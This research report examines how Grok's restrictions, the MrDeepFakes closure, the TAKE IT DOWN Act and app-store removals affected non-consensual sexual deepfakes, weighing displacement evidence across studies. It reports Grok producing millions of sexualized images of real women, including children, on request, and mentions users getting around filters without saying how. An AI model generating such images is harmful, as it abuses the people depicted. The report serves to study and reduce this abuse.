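The @Grok account posted 311,762 images of all kinds in the nine days before Musk's bikini picture. In the next nine days it posted more than 4.4 million, 14 times as many. The number of people with a lasting wish for fake nudes is very unlikely to have grown that much in nine days, so many of the new users must have been willing to make such a picture only when it was free, it took one sentence and everyone seemed to be doing it.

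One victim's account in The Star fits this explanation. A 23-year-old student had posted a photo of herself with her boyfriend at a bar. On New Year's Day she found that two strangers had used Grok to alter it. The first had removed the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and the second had made the result more revealing. It seems unlikely that either man would have paid a nudify website for a picture of a stranger.

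Oh's figures make it unlikely that the surge in public images was displacement, with these users moving to Grok from other tools. Even if every new picture on the five websites had moved to X, those pictures would account for between 1% and 6% of Grok's output.

Grok produced far more public images than other sources did, but it may not have produced far more than people made privately with other tools. The ten largest nudify websites received 161 million visits between December and February, or about 1.8 million a day, according to ISD. If one visit in 11 produced an image, those sites made about as many images a day as Oh counted on Grok.

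Ease alone also doesn't explain the timing of the surge. The @Grok account had already been editing photos for about eight months, and the new button led to the website, not to public replies. Musk's post showed a huge audience what the tool could do and presented it as a joke. Looser safeguards may also have contributed. Indicator cites a CNN report that the abuse followed a meeting at which Musk complained about limits on Grok's images.

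Opportunity theory is consistent with this, because people have to notice an opportunity before they can take it. But the surge is evidence for the combined effect of ease, publicity and an audience. A nudify website that became equally easy to use, without the publicity and audience, might gain far fewer users.

### The fall on X

The first sign that revealing images made up a smaller share of Grok's output came within days of the paywall. AI Forensics, a European research group, had found that about half of 20,000 Grok images from December 25 to January 1 showed people in minimal clothing, most of them women. Its *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share was below 10% by January 13–14.

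That second sample was taken before X's January 14 announcement could have had much effect. AI Forensics interpreted the change as a sign that X had already added some safeguards. The paywall could also have contributed, but only if such pictures made up a larger share of free users' requests than of paying users'. If both groups had requested the same mix, a paywall would have reduced the number of images without changing the share.

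Conger and colleagues write that the paywall also significantly reduced the number of images, though they give no figure. After January 14, Grok mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still produced pictures of them in other close-fitting outfits. It also continued to undress men, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026).

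ISD tracked the requests over a longer period and found more than 428,000 posts between November and April 1 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most appeared between the end of December and January 11. There were about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March.

If the peak lasted two weeks, it averaged at least 15,000 requests a day. The average was about 1,200 in February and 500 in March, a fall of roughly 97% from the peak. ISD's search must have missed most requests, since Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. The trend is still informative if the search missed a similar proportion each month, but the real fall would be smaller if users changed their wording to get past the new filters.

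There is some sign that the restrictions had an effect. The study *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* covers February 19 to March 27, after both restrictions took effect. It found 1,526 cases among 50,041 conversations in which Grok produced an image, or 3.05%. In 57 of them the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and excluding those lowers the rate to 2.94%. Only 5.2% of the cases involved a change into swimwear, which had been the typical request in early January.

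### Had Grok stopped or not?

ISD remarks that Grok "appears to have stopped producing the requested content", while another study found new cases throughout the following weeks. These findings are compatible because ISD searched for requests and qualitatively checked how Grok responded to them. The other study started from images that Grok had made, so its sample contains no refusals.

The 3% in the study is a share of the images Grok made, so it doesn't measure how often a request succeeded. If 1,000 people asked Grok to undress someone and it refused 970 of them, a researcher who read a selection of the requests would see almost nothing but refusals, while one who collected the finished images would find 30 sexual deepfakes.

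The cases were also concentrated among a few users. They came from 839 accounts, but 170 repeat requesters were responsible for 56.2% of them, and the nine most active were responsible for 20.3%. This resembles what was left in the invented example after the casual users gave up.

However, the study has no data from before the restrictions, so the same people might have dominated in December. The true share of repeat users is also probably higher than the reported one in five, because the researchers collected only part of Grok's activity, about 55,000 conversations a day, and a user who made ten pictures might appear in the sample once.

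A single annotator made the final decision on each case, to spare colleagues from seeing the material. The researchers also lost 1,436 conversations because the images were no longer available. If X had removed those images for being abusive, the true rate would be higher than 3%.

### Could something else explain the fall?

No similar network kept a free, public undressing tool running through January, so there is no control group. Several other things also changed at the same time.

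The most obvious explanation is that people got bored. In a piece updated on the day of the paywall, Indicator predicted that the bikini requests would "probably peter out as the trend dissipates". Requests halved between February and March, when X had announced nothing new. Interest may have faded, or users may have slowly learned that Grok would refuse.

Boredom is a weaker explanation for the drop in January. The peak ISD measured ended two days after the paywall, and the share of pictures showing minimal clothing fell by at least four-fifths in about two weeks. Online fads can pass that quickly, but it would be a coincidence if this one had passed just as X began charging.

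Press coverage may have both increased and reduced use of the tool. ISD counted 3,307 posts of news coverage about synthetic intimate images in December and 18,510 in January. Early stories made people aware of the tool, while later ones made using it more embarrassing and brought in regulators. Malaysia and Indonesia cut off access on January 11, which removed users for a reason unrelated to the paywall. X imposed the restrictions when coverage was at its height, so their effect can't be separated from that of the outcry that led to them.

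Different definitions could exaggerate the fall, but the differences would have to be extreme to account for all of it. CCDH classified 65% of images as sexualized in early January, and the later study found sexual deepfakes in about 3% of image conversations. The later definition is much narrower because it required a request to sexualize someone who appeared to be real. If the rate had not changed, fewer than one in 20 of CCDH's sexualized images would have met that definition. If one in three met it, the share fell from about 22% to 3%.

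Abuse in public replies on X almost certainly fell a great deal. The restrictions probably caused a large part of the immediate drop, though exactly how much is unknown.

### Where the users could have gone

The nearest substitute for the @Grok account was Grok's own website and app, which remained open and would make pictures that the account would not. AI Forensics found that they could produce full nudity and sexual acts. The website was arguably better than the account for someone who wanted a realistic picture of a particular woman, but it was less useful to someone who wanted an audience.

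Some committed users had preferred privacy from the start. Indicator quotes a member of a Telegram group where people exchanged advice on making sexual deepfakes with Grok. He complained that public requests under women's posts would "destroy grok fakes" and belonged in private groups. The paywall on public replies removed something users like him hadn't wanted, and in their view casual users were to blame for the crackdown that followed.

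Visits to Grok's website rose from 271.1 million in December to 314 million in January, according to figures from the analytics company Similarweb reported by AIGazine. First-time visitors increased by 75%. Displacement from X could explain the increases, but so could curiosity about a chatbot that was in the news every day. The figures cover every use of Grok, and the January total combines the nine days before the paywall with the three weeks after it.

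The published figures for nudify websites are even less helpful, because ISD gives only a single average for December to March, about 40 million unique visitors a month, which can't show whether traffic rose after January 9. Indicator reported that ten leading nudify sites had just over 10 million visits in October 2025, up 4% in six months. ISD's ten largest sites averaged about 54 million visits a month over the winter, but comparing the two totals doesn't show how much traffic grew, because ISD also included face-swap and general editing tools that can be misused.

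### How much displacement would cancel the gain?

The Grok figures allow a rough estimate of how many images other routes would have to produce to cancel what the restrictions prevented.

Conger and colleagues' total works out to about 200,000 sexualized images of women a day. The share of Grok's pictures that showed minimal clothing then fell by at least four-fifths. If we assume the total number of pictures also halved, sexualized images fell by at least 90%, or about 180,000 a day.

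The restrictions may have caused only part of that fall, and other routes would have to replace only that part to offset the restrictions. The next table converts that part into additional visits to the ten largest nudify sites, starting from ISD's average of 1.8 million visits a day. Nobody knows how many visits end in a picture, so the table shows two possibilities.

| Part of the fall due to the restrictions | Images a day needed to cancel it | Rise in visits if half of them produce an image | Rise in visits if one in ten does |
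|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 180,000 | 20% | 100% |
| Half | 90,000 | 10% | 50% |
| A quarter | 45,000 | 5% | 25% |

The market had been growing by 4% in six months, so the doubling in a month shown at the top right would be unusual enough to stand out in monthly data, but a 5% rise would not. Displacement can more easily cancel the gain unnoticed when nudify sites turn more of their visits into pictures and when the restrictions achieved less.

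Displacement to Grok's own website would be even harder to detect. The site had about 10 million visits a day in January, so one additional sexual image for every 56 visits would replace all 180,000. Traffic figures could not show that increase. xAI would have to count the images, and it told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it had no reliable way to do so for the app and website.

It still seems unlikely that all of the abuse moved elsewhere, because many of the January users were joining a public joke. This is an inference from their apparent motives, since nobody observed what they did after Grok was restricted.

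Two adjustments could change the result. The first accounts for how harmful the replacements are. If they are twice as harmful on average, it would take only half as many to cancel the gain.

The total also depends on how quickly interest would have faded without the restrictions, because 180,000 images a day was the rate at the height of a craze. Assuming the restrictions caused the whole fall, they prevented about 1.8 million images if interest would otherwise have halved every week, and about 7.8 million if it would have halved every 30 days.

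Neither restriction did much about pictures that already existed. Of the 101 sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample, 29 were still public on X on January 15. Even after X removed a post, the picture remained available at its own web address, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. In late March, ISD still found sexualized images that Grok had made in December.

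### Five recommendations from January

During the surge, analysts at CIR, a research group that investigates online abuse, collected the requests to Grok that they could find in one hour on January 7 and analyzed 1,625 of them. Women were the subject of 72%, and 98% of those requests were sexual. Requests about men were more often meant to humiliate them, although 66% were also sexual. CIR's *Grok'd* draws five lessons from this sample, and later evidence supports some better than others.

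CIR's first lesson is that platforms should block the most common phrases. More than half of the requests used the same or similar wording, so a simple filter could have stopped many of them without affecting ordinary users. Such a filter probably would have worked on people who were copying one another, but it would do less against the cases that remained in February and March, many of which looked like ordinary photo editing.

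The second is to identify and punish the heaviest users. CIR noted that the paywall, which critics attacked for turning abuse into a paid feature, also made users easier to trace through their billing details. X accepts cryptocurrency, which makes tracing harder, but CIR thought the paywall would still put off casual users. The later study strengthens the case for targeting heavy users, since banning nine accounts would have removed a fifth of the cases it found, provided their owners did not return under other names.

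The third lesson is to restrict every way of accessing the tool. After the paywall took effect, a CIR employee used Grok's website to alter a childhood photo of themselves to show them in a bikini, without logging in or proving their age. This lesson matters most for displacement because xAI controlled both the blocked route and the easiest substitute, and could have closed them on the same day.

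The fourth is to keep updating the safeguards. On January 9 the analysts took 15 minutes to find two ways people were getting around them. The fifth is for the law to treat AI-made sexual images as abuse, whichever service makes them. CIR believed that Britain's Online Safety Act covered Grok's pictures on X but might not cover the same pictures on Grok's website.

CIR also argued that basic safeguards work, since other chatbots, such as ChatGPT, had been "far less visibly abused". But ChatGPT doesn't post its pictures under strangers' photos, so abuse of it would be harder to see even if it were common. Indicator pointed out that WIRED magazine had found people using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to make such images too.

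### Grok during the rest of 2026

The reduction on X seems to have lasted at least until summer. In June, researchers told WIRED that the filters appeared to have reduced the undressing of real people and that fewer such images were appearing on X, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Users on Reddit and deepfake forums were complaining about the stricter moderation, which is useful evidence because they were still trying to make these images and finding it harder.

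On Grok's website, however, WIRED looked through hundreds of public links and found dozens of sexual deepfakes, including nudity and sexual acts. The women depicted included the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Pictures on the site are private by default, so WIRED could see only what users had chosen to share. The images disappeared after the magazine asked about them. When WIRED tried similar requests on other chatbots, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused them all, while Google's Gemini refused one and fulfilled another.

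The Privacy Commissioner of Canada reported the same month. X and xAI had by then introduced several layers of safeguards, but the Commissioner found that they had not shown how well these worked, and left the complaint unresolved. X said that, as of March 6, it had removed 126 posts with abusive sexual images after reports from Canadian users. That number depends on how many people complained and how X responded, so it can't be used to estimate how many images there were.

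In May, SpaceX, which by then owned both companies, told investors it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities connected with Grok. A cost that large gives the company a reason to keep the restrictions, a reason the operator of an anonymous nudify website doesn't have.

The European Commission opened an investigation in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It had still not reached a decision by December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports. She also cites internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot was growing towards more than 80 million users a month.

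## What happened when a large deepfake site closed as a new law passed?

MrDeepFakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfake videos, closed in spring 2025, within a week of the US House of Representatives passing the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The closure gave researchers more to study than X's restriction of Grok, for which they had no similar service to use as a control. Two researchers at Princeton University counted posts on three other forums before and after the closure, in the most direct published test of displacement for this kind of abuse. They found more activity on all three forums and concluded that the abuse had mostly moved. The increase is fairly well supported, but the evidence that it came from MrDeepFakes is weak.

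### From Reddit to MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes was itself a product of displacement. It opened about a week after Reddit banned its forum r/deepfakes in 2018, according to *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes little activity in the site's first few years and rapid growth from 2021, when Google searches for deepfakes were also rising.

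Han and colleagues collected the site's public pages in late 2023. They found 42,986 videos of 3,803 named people, with more than 1.5 billion views. Only 1,880 users had posted a video, and 657 of them had uploaded over 95% of the videos. The site's rules allowed only videos of celebrities, but when the researchers looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often, 271 fell far short of the site's threshold for fame.

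The site also had tutorials and a market for commissions, where a custom video cost $87.50 on average. Making a realistic one usually took thousands of pictures of the person's face, a powerful graphics card and skill with difficult software. MrDeepFakes therefore had a small group of committed makers and a very large audience that needed no special skill or equipment to watch.

In May 2022, Google banned people from training deepfake models on Colab, a service that provides computing power, some of it free. Members of MrDeepFakes complained of interruptions and almost immediately began sharing ways around the ban. Others looked for paid services or considered buying their own hardware. Han and colleagues could not count how many gave up, but they judged from the discussions that such bans make deepfakes significantly more expensive to produce and may turn away people with less money or skill.

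Even some committed makers may have wanted a reason to quit. When members asked in February 2024 what a federal ban would mean, one of the site's staff replied that it would let him or her quit without feeling bad about it.

### The law and the closure

Publishing an intimate image in violation of the TAKE IT DOWN Act can carry up to two years in prison, according to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026). For a deepfake of an adult, prosecutors must show that the person is identifiable, that the image is sexually explicit and not a matter of public concern, and that the poster intended or caused harm. Platforms had a year to prepare for the Act's 48-hour removal rule, which also covers identical copies they know of.

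The House vote and the closure came amid several other events that could have affected the same users.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 16 | British deadline for websites to assess their risk of hosting illegal content |
| April 14–25 | 4chan is offline |
| April 23 | The model repository Civitai announces changes to its content rules |
| April 28 | The House passes the TAKE IT DOWN Act |
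| May 4 | MrDeepFakes displays a closure notice |
| May 19 | President Trump signs the Act |
| May 23 | Civitai pauses credit card payments |

It isn't clear that the law contributed to the closure. According to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025), the closure notice cited a loss of data and the permanent withdrawal of a "critical service provider". Journalists had also just asked a Canadian pharmacist about his role in running the site. The founder of the investigative group Bellingcat (2025), which took part in that inquiry, said the closure "seems related to our investigation". Patriquin (2025) reports in *Ontario pharmacist is behind notorious AI-generated porn site* that the site had more than 650,000 users and over two billion views by then.

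Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treat the vote and the closure as one event, dated April 28, and examine what happened on other forums afterwards.

### Three forums and their controls

The researchers withheld the names of two forums to avoid sending them visitors. Website A has a section for deepfakes of adults famous enough to meet its criteria, which makes it the closest match to MrDeepFakes. Website B hosts sexual pictures that users label, and the researchers followed three of the labels: "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities". The third forum is 4chan's adult request board, where users ask others to find or make sexual images. The researchers read the text of 1,000 of the board's opening posts and classified 86.1% as requests for sexual deepfakes. Most seemed to concern private individuals, whom users often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

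The study covers the 48 weeks from November 2024 to the end of September 2025, 23 of them after the House vote. The researchers counted the posts made each week. On the two unnamed sites, they also counted each week's newly active contributors, meaning people who had not posted in the previous two months.

For each series, the researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other pornographic sections of the same site that followed the deepfake section as closely as possible before April 28. If the whole site became more popular, the mix should rise too. The estimated effect is the gap between the real count and the mix after April 28.

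A gap can also open by chance, so they ran placebo tests. They pretended that the event had hit some other section, such as one for amateur pictures, built a control for that section and measured its gap. They repeated this for every usable section and ranked the results by a ratio:

ratio = average squared gap after the event ÷ average squared gap before it

If a control is typically off by 10 posts a week before the event and 80 afterwards, the ratio of the squared errors is 80² ÷ 10² = 64. The p-value is the deepfake section's rank divided by the number of sections compared, so a rank of 1 among 50 sections gives a p-value of 0.02.

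| Series | Average weekly gap | Rank | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Website A, deepfake posts | +737.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, newly active contributors | +111.2 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" posts | +102.7 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, newly active contributors of "AI-generated" posts | +11.1 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" posts | +17.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
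| Website B, "Celebrities" posts | −64.8 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, posts on the request board | +3,294.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

On Website A, the gap is about half of the deepfake section's average weekly posts over the whole period. On 4chan it is about a third of the request board's average, and on Website B it is 11–12% of the average for "AI-generated" posts.

Of the five increases that ranked first, the one on 4chan looks the most dramatic but has the weakest statistical support. Only ten boards were suitable for the comparison, including the request board, so the p-value could not fall below 0.1, however many posts people added. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro mark the result as significant because it reached that minimum. It doesn't meet the usual threshold of 0.05, which would have required at least 20 boards.

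On Website B, the label that best fits sexual deepfakes is "Fakes", which users apply to pictures altered to look like somebody else. Posts with that label kept growing at about the rate the control predicted. The increase was in posts labelled "AI-generated", which also covers pictures of women who don't exist. Users nervous about the new law may also have dropped "Fakes" or "Celebrities" and kept "AI-generated", in which case the counts would rise even if they posted the same pictures as before. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule this out, so Website B is poor evidence that sexual deepfakes increased.

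### When the increases began

Posts on Website A began to diverge from the control in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote and seven weeks before MrDeepFakes closed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reran the analysis with March 16 as the start. If nothing unusual had happened in the six added weeks, including them should have lowered the average gap from 737 posts to about 585. Instead, it rose to 763. This comparison is approximate because fitting the control to a shorter period changes its level a little. But the ratio also rose from 79 to 635, which also suggests that the change began before the vote.

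The researchers suggest that users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to the British deadline. Either is possible, but it's unclear why a threat of enforcement would make people post more on a site that faced the same British rules. The closure of MrDeepFakes can't explain an increase that began seven weeks earlier, unless its users had advance warning.

The increase on 4chan came at the right time, but the site had returned from an 11-day outage only three days before the vote. A synthetic control can account for an outage that affects every board only if the boards recover at the same speed, and people with unmet requests may have come back sooner than people who browse pictures. A backlog of requests would probably clear within a few weeks, so it can't easily explain a gap that averages 3,294 posts over five months. The outage could still have changed which users returned.

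The 4chan figure also counts posts, most of which are not requests. The board had 496,531 posts in 42,234 threads during the study, or about 12 per thread. At that rate, 3,294 additional posts a week would make about 280 threads, roughly 240 of which would open with a request for a sexual deepfake. That would still be a substantial increase, but the additional posts could instead come from longer conversations in the same number of threads.

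### Were these the users of MrDeepFakes?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compare the forums they studied with MrDeepFakes, which they say had 48,734 posts over seven years. That is about 134 posts a week, far below the increases on Website A and 4chan. If the figure is right, the people who posted on MrDeepFakes could not have produced those increases by posting elsewhere at the same rate.

The comparison needs some correction. The researchers attribute the count to Han and colleagues, whose data end in late 2023, less than six years after the site opened. Spreading 48,734 posts over that shorter period gives about 160 a week. The count also matches neither of Han and colleagues' main totals, 42,986 videos and 43,350 forum posts. A lifetime average also understates how busy the site later became. If users had uploaded all 42,986 videos after the start of 2021, the rate would have been about 290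 a week.

Even 290 uploads a week is only 39% of the gap on Website A. Uploading may have kept growing in the site's last 18 months, but it would have had to reach two and a half times that rate to fill the gap.

The units don't match either. A video on MrDeepFakes was one file, while a post on Website A contains nearly nine images, videos or links on average across the whole site. The gap on Website A adds up to about 17,000 posts over 23 weeks, fewer than the number of videos that disappeared with MrDeepFakes. Because posts can be copies, fans who had saved those videos could have filled the gap after May by reposting them, without anyone making a new deepfake. For the women in the videos, the abuse would still have resumed.

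Counting people gives a similar result. Website A gained about 2,560 more newly active contributors than its control over the 23 weeks, although someone who stopped for two months and came back would count twice. Only 1,880 people had ever uploaded a video to MrDeepFakes by late 2023, so displaced uploaders alone can hardly explain the increases. However, the site had 650,000 registered users when it closed, and 0.4% of them would be enough to supply all the newcomers. Displaced viewers might therefore account for part of the increases if some of them began to post.

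The pattern across forums doesn't fit displacement from MrDeepFakes very well. If Cornish and Clarke are right, displaced users should move to the most similar alternative. Website A is the closest match because it features celebrities, but its growth started too early for the closure to explain it. The largest increase was on 4chan's request board, which is a poor substitute for a library of finished celebrity videos because most of its targets are private individuals and somebody else has to make the image.

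### Growth that the control can't remove

AI image tools were improving quickly in early 2025, which could have increased sexual deepfakes with or without a new law. The synthetic control can't correct for this because it consists of other kinds of pornography, such as amateur photographs, and better image generators don't lead people to post more of those. Any growth caused by better tools would therefore appear in the results as an effect of the vote and the closure.

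Such growth seems to have been strong. When the researchers counted, Website A's deepfake section had 104,418 posts in total, of which 75,297 (72%) dated from the roughly one-year study period. Unless the site had deleted many older posts, the section was already expanding very fast and might have outgrown the rest of the site that summer anyway.

Each thread on Website A is usually about one person, which helps separate the two explanations. If users came from MrDeepFakes, threads about the celebrities who had appeared there most often should have grown more than threads about celebrities who had seldom appeared there. Better tools should have increased both kinds of thread. The study of sex advertisements compared cities in the same way.

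The study provides good evidence against a large and immediate deterrent effect on these forums. Sharing on Website A and requests on 4chan did not visibly fall, and the one decline on Website B was within the range of chance.

Growth driven by better tools could hide a smaller deterrent effect. For example, if better tools would have doubled a forum's weekly posts from 1,000 to 2,000, but the law deterred a quarter of those 2,000, researchers would count 1,500 posts and record a 50% increase. The study also has no weekly counts for MrDeepFakes itself, so researchers can't subtract the abuse that ended there to calculate a net effect.

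Users also had little to fear on these forums. Website A appears to ignore removal requests. 4chan deletes threads within days, so a picture may be gone before a removal request arrives. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no sign of removals under the Act on any of the forums. Their data end more than seven months before platforms had to comply with it, so they measured the response to a law that had been announced but barely enforced.

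In other research from the same period, Medeiros and colleagues found that many members of the 4chan and Reddit communities they studied knew about the regulations and were unconcerned. People who were worried may have stopped posting, though, and a study of posts would not include them.

However, some evidence suggests that laws may deter this abuse. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) describes a study that searched for legislators' names on websites that produce deepfakes. Legislators were meaningfully less likely to appear if their country had an explicit law against the abuse. But countries with such laws may differ in other ways that could explain the result, such as how well known their politicians are abroad.

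### Enforcement since May 2026

The duty to remove images took effect on May 19, 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, opened a website for complaints that day. The week before, the FTC (2026) had written to 15 large companies, including Meta, Reddit, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline.

Most large platforms had set up a way to report sexual deepfakes. Journalists for Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* found one on 15 of the 16 apps and platforms they checked. Having a reporting method doesn't show how quickly a company acts or how it decides. Advocates told Axios, for *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026), that companies reveal too little about those decisions. Lawyers also disagree about how hard a platform must look for copies. The Act asks for "reasonable efforts", and Orrick's *Nonconsensual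 Intimate Images Online* (2026) says it is unclear what that means.

A legal duty can make companies act faster. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) describes research in which X removed AI-made nudes far faster after complaints under copyright law than after complaints under its own policy. Faster removal would mean fewer people see an image on X, but it would do little about forums that ignore requests.

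On May 20 the FTC warned 12 nudify websites that they could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). The FTC states in its letter that the letter is not a formal finding, and lists the lack of a process for requesting removal as one of the failings. A nudify website could correct that by adding a form and still keep generating fake nude images of people, because the Act covers publishing an image but not making one.

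The government has used the criminal part of the law against a few people and one large site. Federal prosecutors in New York announced two arrests in May. In June the government seized two web addresses that had carried hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women, including politicians and journalists. The US Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* describes this as the first seizure of a domain under the Act.

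An operator whose web address is seized can still put the same files on a new one, as the booter operators did within hours. In this case, Italian police had alerted the Americans, who shared their evidence with France. French police then arrested a suspect in Nice on June 10 and seized cryptocurrency, which should make a quick return harder.

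## Do nudify services come back after being removed?

Many operators of nudify services have returned after being removed, under new names or inside apps that look harmless. Operators lose income when their tools are removed, which gives them a reason to return, while users who lose access may lose interest. App stores have still made openly marketed nudify apps harder to find. No published study has counted how many customers gave up as a result, so there is much better evidence about sellers than about buyers.

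### How the services make money

Once visitors have used up their free images, they have to subscribe or buy credits, which typically cost 10 to 50 cents per image on the sites ISD examined in March 2026. One site claimed to have paid more than $2.6 million to affiliates who send it customers, at up to 40% of revenue. If that is true, their referrals brought in at least $6.5 million.

Mantzarlis (2025) reviewed 85 websites in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* and estimated that the industry earned up to $36 million a year. If every customer paid $10 to $20 for a monthly subscription, that would mean 150,000 to 300,000 customers in an average month. The sites have tens of millions of visitors a month, so most visitors probably pay nothing. A removal is most likely to put off these non-paying visitors, but the operator would lose little revenue from their absence in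 the short run.

Many nudify sites show the logos of familiar card companies. ISD examined 28 of the busier sites and found that card payments often went through an intermediary that converted them to cryptocurrency. The customer sees an ordinary checkout page, while the bank may have little sign of what the money is for. At least four of the 28 also took Telegram Stars, the messaging service's internal currency. Customers can buy Stars through Apple or Google, so both companies may be processing payments for tools they ban from their own stores.

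One site with more than a million visitors a month also recruited people to collect payments through their personal payment-app accounts and pass the money on. The effort this takes suggests that these businesses have trouble keeping access to ordinary card payments.

### How large is the market?

ISD found an average of about 40 million unique visitors a month across 181 nudify websites, the largest of which had more than nine million. In September 2023, the analysis company Graphika counted 24 million visitors to such sites, according to Fortune (2023). Graphika's figure covered 34 services, so the number of services appears to have grown fivefold and their audience by two-thirds.

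The two counts can't show this, because ISD's includes face-swap sites and general image editors as well as sites that specialize in undressing people. ISD also looked for sites in three search engines and in links from social media, and a more thorough search will find more sites even if the market hasn't changed. The average service had about 700,000 visitors in Graphika's count and 250,000 in ISD's, excluding 21 ISD sites without traffic data. The lower average doesn't show that services shrank either, since a longer list usually includes more small sites.

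Visitor totals may also be inaccurate. They are estimates from a model, and if ISD added up the visitors to each site, someone who visited three sites would be counted three times.

Following the same sites over time is more informative, and Indicator did this for the ten leading sites it tracked. Their combined traffic grew by only 4% in six months, to about 10 million visits in October 2025. But one well-known service had 1.98 million visits that month, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. If it was among the ten, it gained about a million visits while the group gained only 400,000, so the other nine must have lost about 600,000. Customers may have moved between services, as drug buyers did when markets closed. The figure covers only the service's main address, so the service may also have gained visitors there by redirecting them from its other addresses.

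### What happened in the app stores

In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* identified 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store that could undress a woman in a photo. Of these, 38 were in both stores, so there were 64 different apps. The group, which investigates large technology companies, tested them with AI-generated pictures of fictional women. Apple said it removed 28, although the group counted 27, and Google removed 31, so a little over half of the identified apps disappeared from each store.

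Some developers changed their apps instead. A Polish company released an Android update with stronger detection of nude images and said the iPhone version needed more time. Fixing an app stops the abuse without giving its other users a reason to look for a replacement.

Researchers went back to the stores several times during the year.

| Month in 2026 | Who searched | Search terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
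| March | ISD | Common words for nudify tools | Numerous apps |
| April | Tech Transparency Project | Explicit words | About 40% of the top results could undress women |
| June | ISD | Same words as in March | No apps |
| October | Tech Transparency Project | Explicit words and ordinary editing terms | 135 apps |

In April, three months after the first removals, both stores were helping people find nudify apps. The Tech Transparency Project found that they ran advertisements for the apps in some search results and that their autocomplete functions suggested more search terms. eWeek's *Apple, Google Face Scrutiny as ‘Nudify’ Apps Hit 483M Downloads* reports the 40% figure. It isn't clear how many of the April apps had survived the January removals and how many were new or renamed.

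In July, San Francisco sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps, Tate (2026) reports in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*. The city accused the companies of processing payments for illegal purchases and gave them 28 days to reply, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026). Apple said it had removed three of the apps and was closing their developers' accounts. Closing an account also prevents the developer from using it to submit another app.

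The June and October results don't contradict each other, because the researchers searched for different things. Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) used accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy and tested the first 15 apps from each of 14 searches, most of them for ordinary phrases about editing photos and videos. Both stores had by then blocked four of the explicit terms, and Apple had blocked a fifth. Searching for those words would therefore have failed in October, as it did in June, but apps that could nudify images were still available under ordinary descriptions.

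The October search was wider than the January one, so the number of apps may not have doubled between them. The 135 apps found in October had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue, compared with 705 million downloads and $117 million for the January apps. These totals probably come mainly from popular editing apps that most people use for purposes other than making nude images, so they don't measure the market for abuse.

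The October investigation also showed that removing an app may affect only new customers. Apps that Apple and Google had removed from their stores still worked on the test phones.

On October 16, three days after the investigators asked for comment, Apple announced rules banning apps that generate intimate images without consent and tightening its ban on hidden features. The investigators collected their evidence before this change, so it is too early to judge the new rules' effect.

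### Apps that don't call themselves nudify tools

An app store that screens for suspicious words will miss most of the face-swap apps that can make these images. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, ran the face-swap test that Mai and colleagues describe. They collected 420 apps and tested the 155 that worked and let users combine any two photos. They tried each app on four pairs of AI-generated pictures, each with one clothed person and one nude body. None of the 155 apps described itself as a nudify app, but all four attempts worked in 109 of them. Another 16 blocked some attempts, and 30 blocked all four.

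The 30 safe apps show that developers can block these images. But developers need to test their filters on more than one kind of picture, because eight of the 16 partly safe apps failed only on a picture of one person with dark skin.

Store rules may make a difference. Of the iPhone apps, 80% had no working safeguard, compared with 59% of the Android apps. Google already required apps with generative AI to block prohibited content, while Apple had no specific rule of this kind. But the two groups of apps may differ in other ways, and most of the Android apps failed despite Google's rule. Eric Zeng told Indicator that neither the developers nor the stores were taking the necessary precautions.

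Some of these apps were not easy substitutes for someone looking for a free tool. Of the 109 without safeguards, 61 charged for face swapping, and the average price was $5.47.

Other developers hide what their apps do. In November 2026, AI Forensics and WIRED exposed a network of more than 400 apps and domains that posed as services such as pet portraits and language lessons, according to *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds* (Patel, 2026). *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the investigators traced the network to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong.

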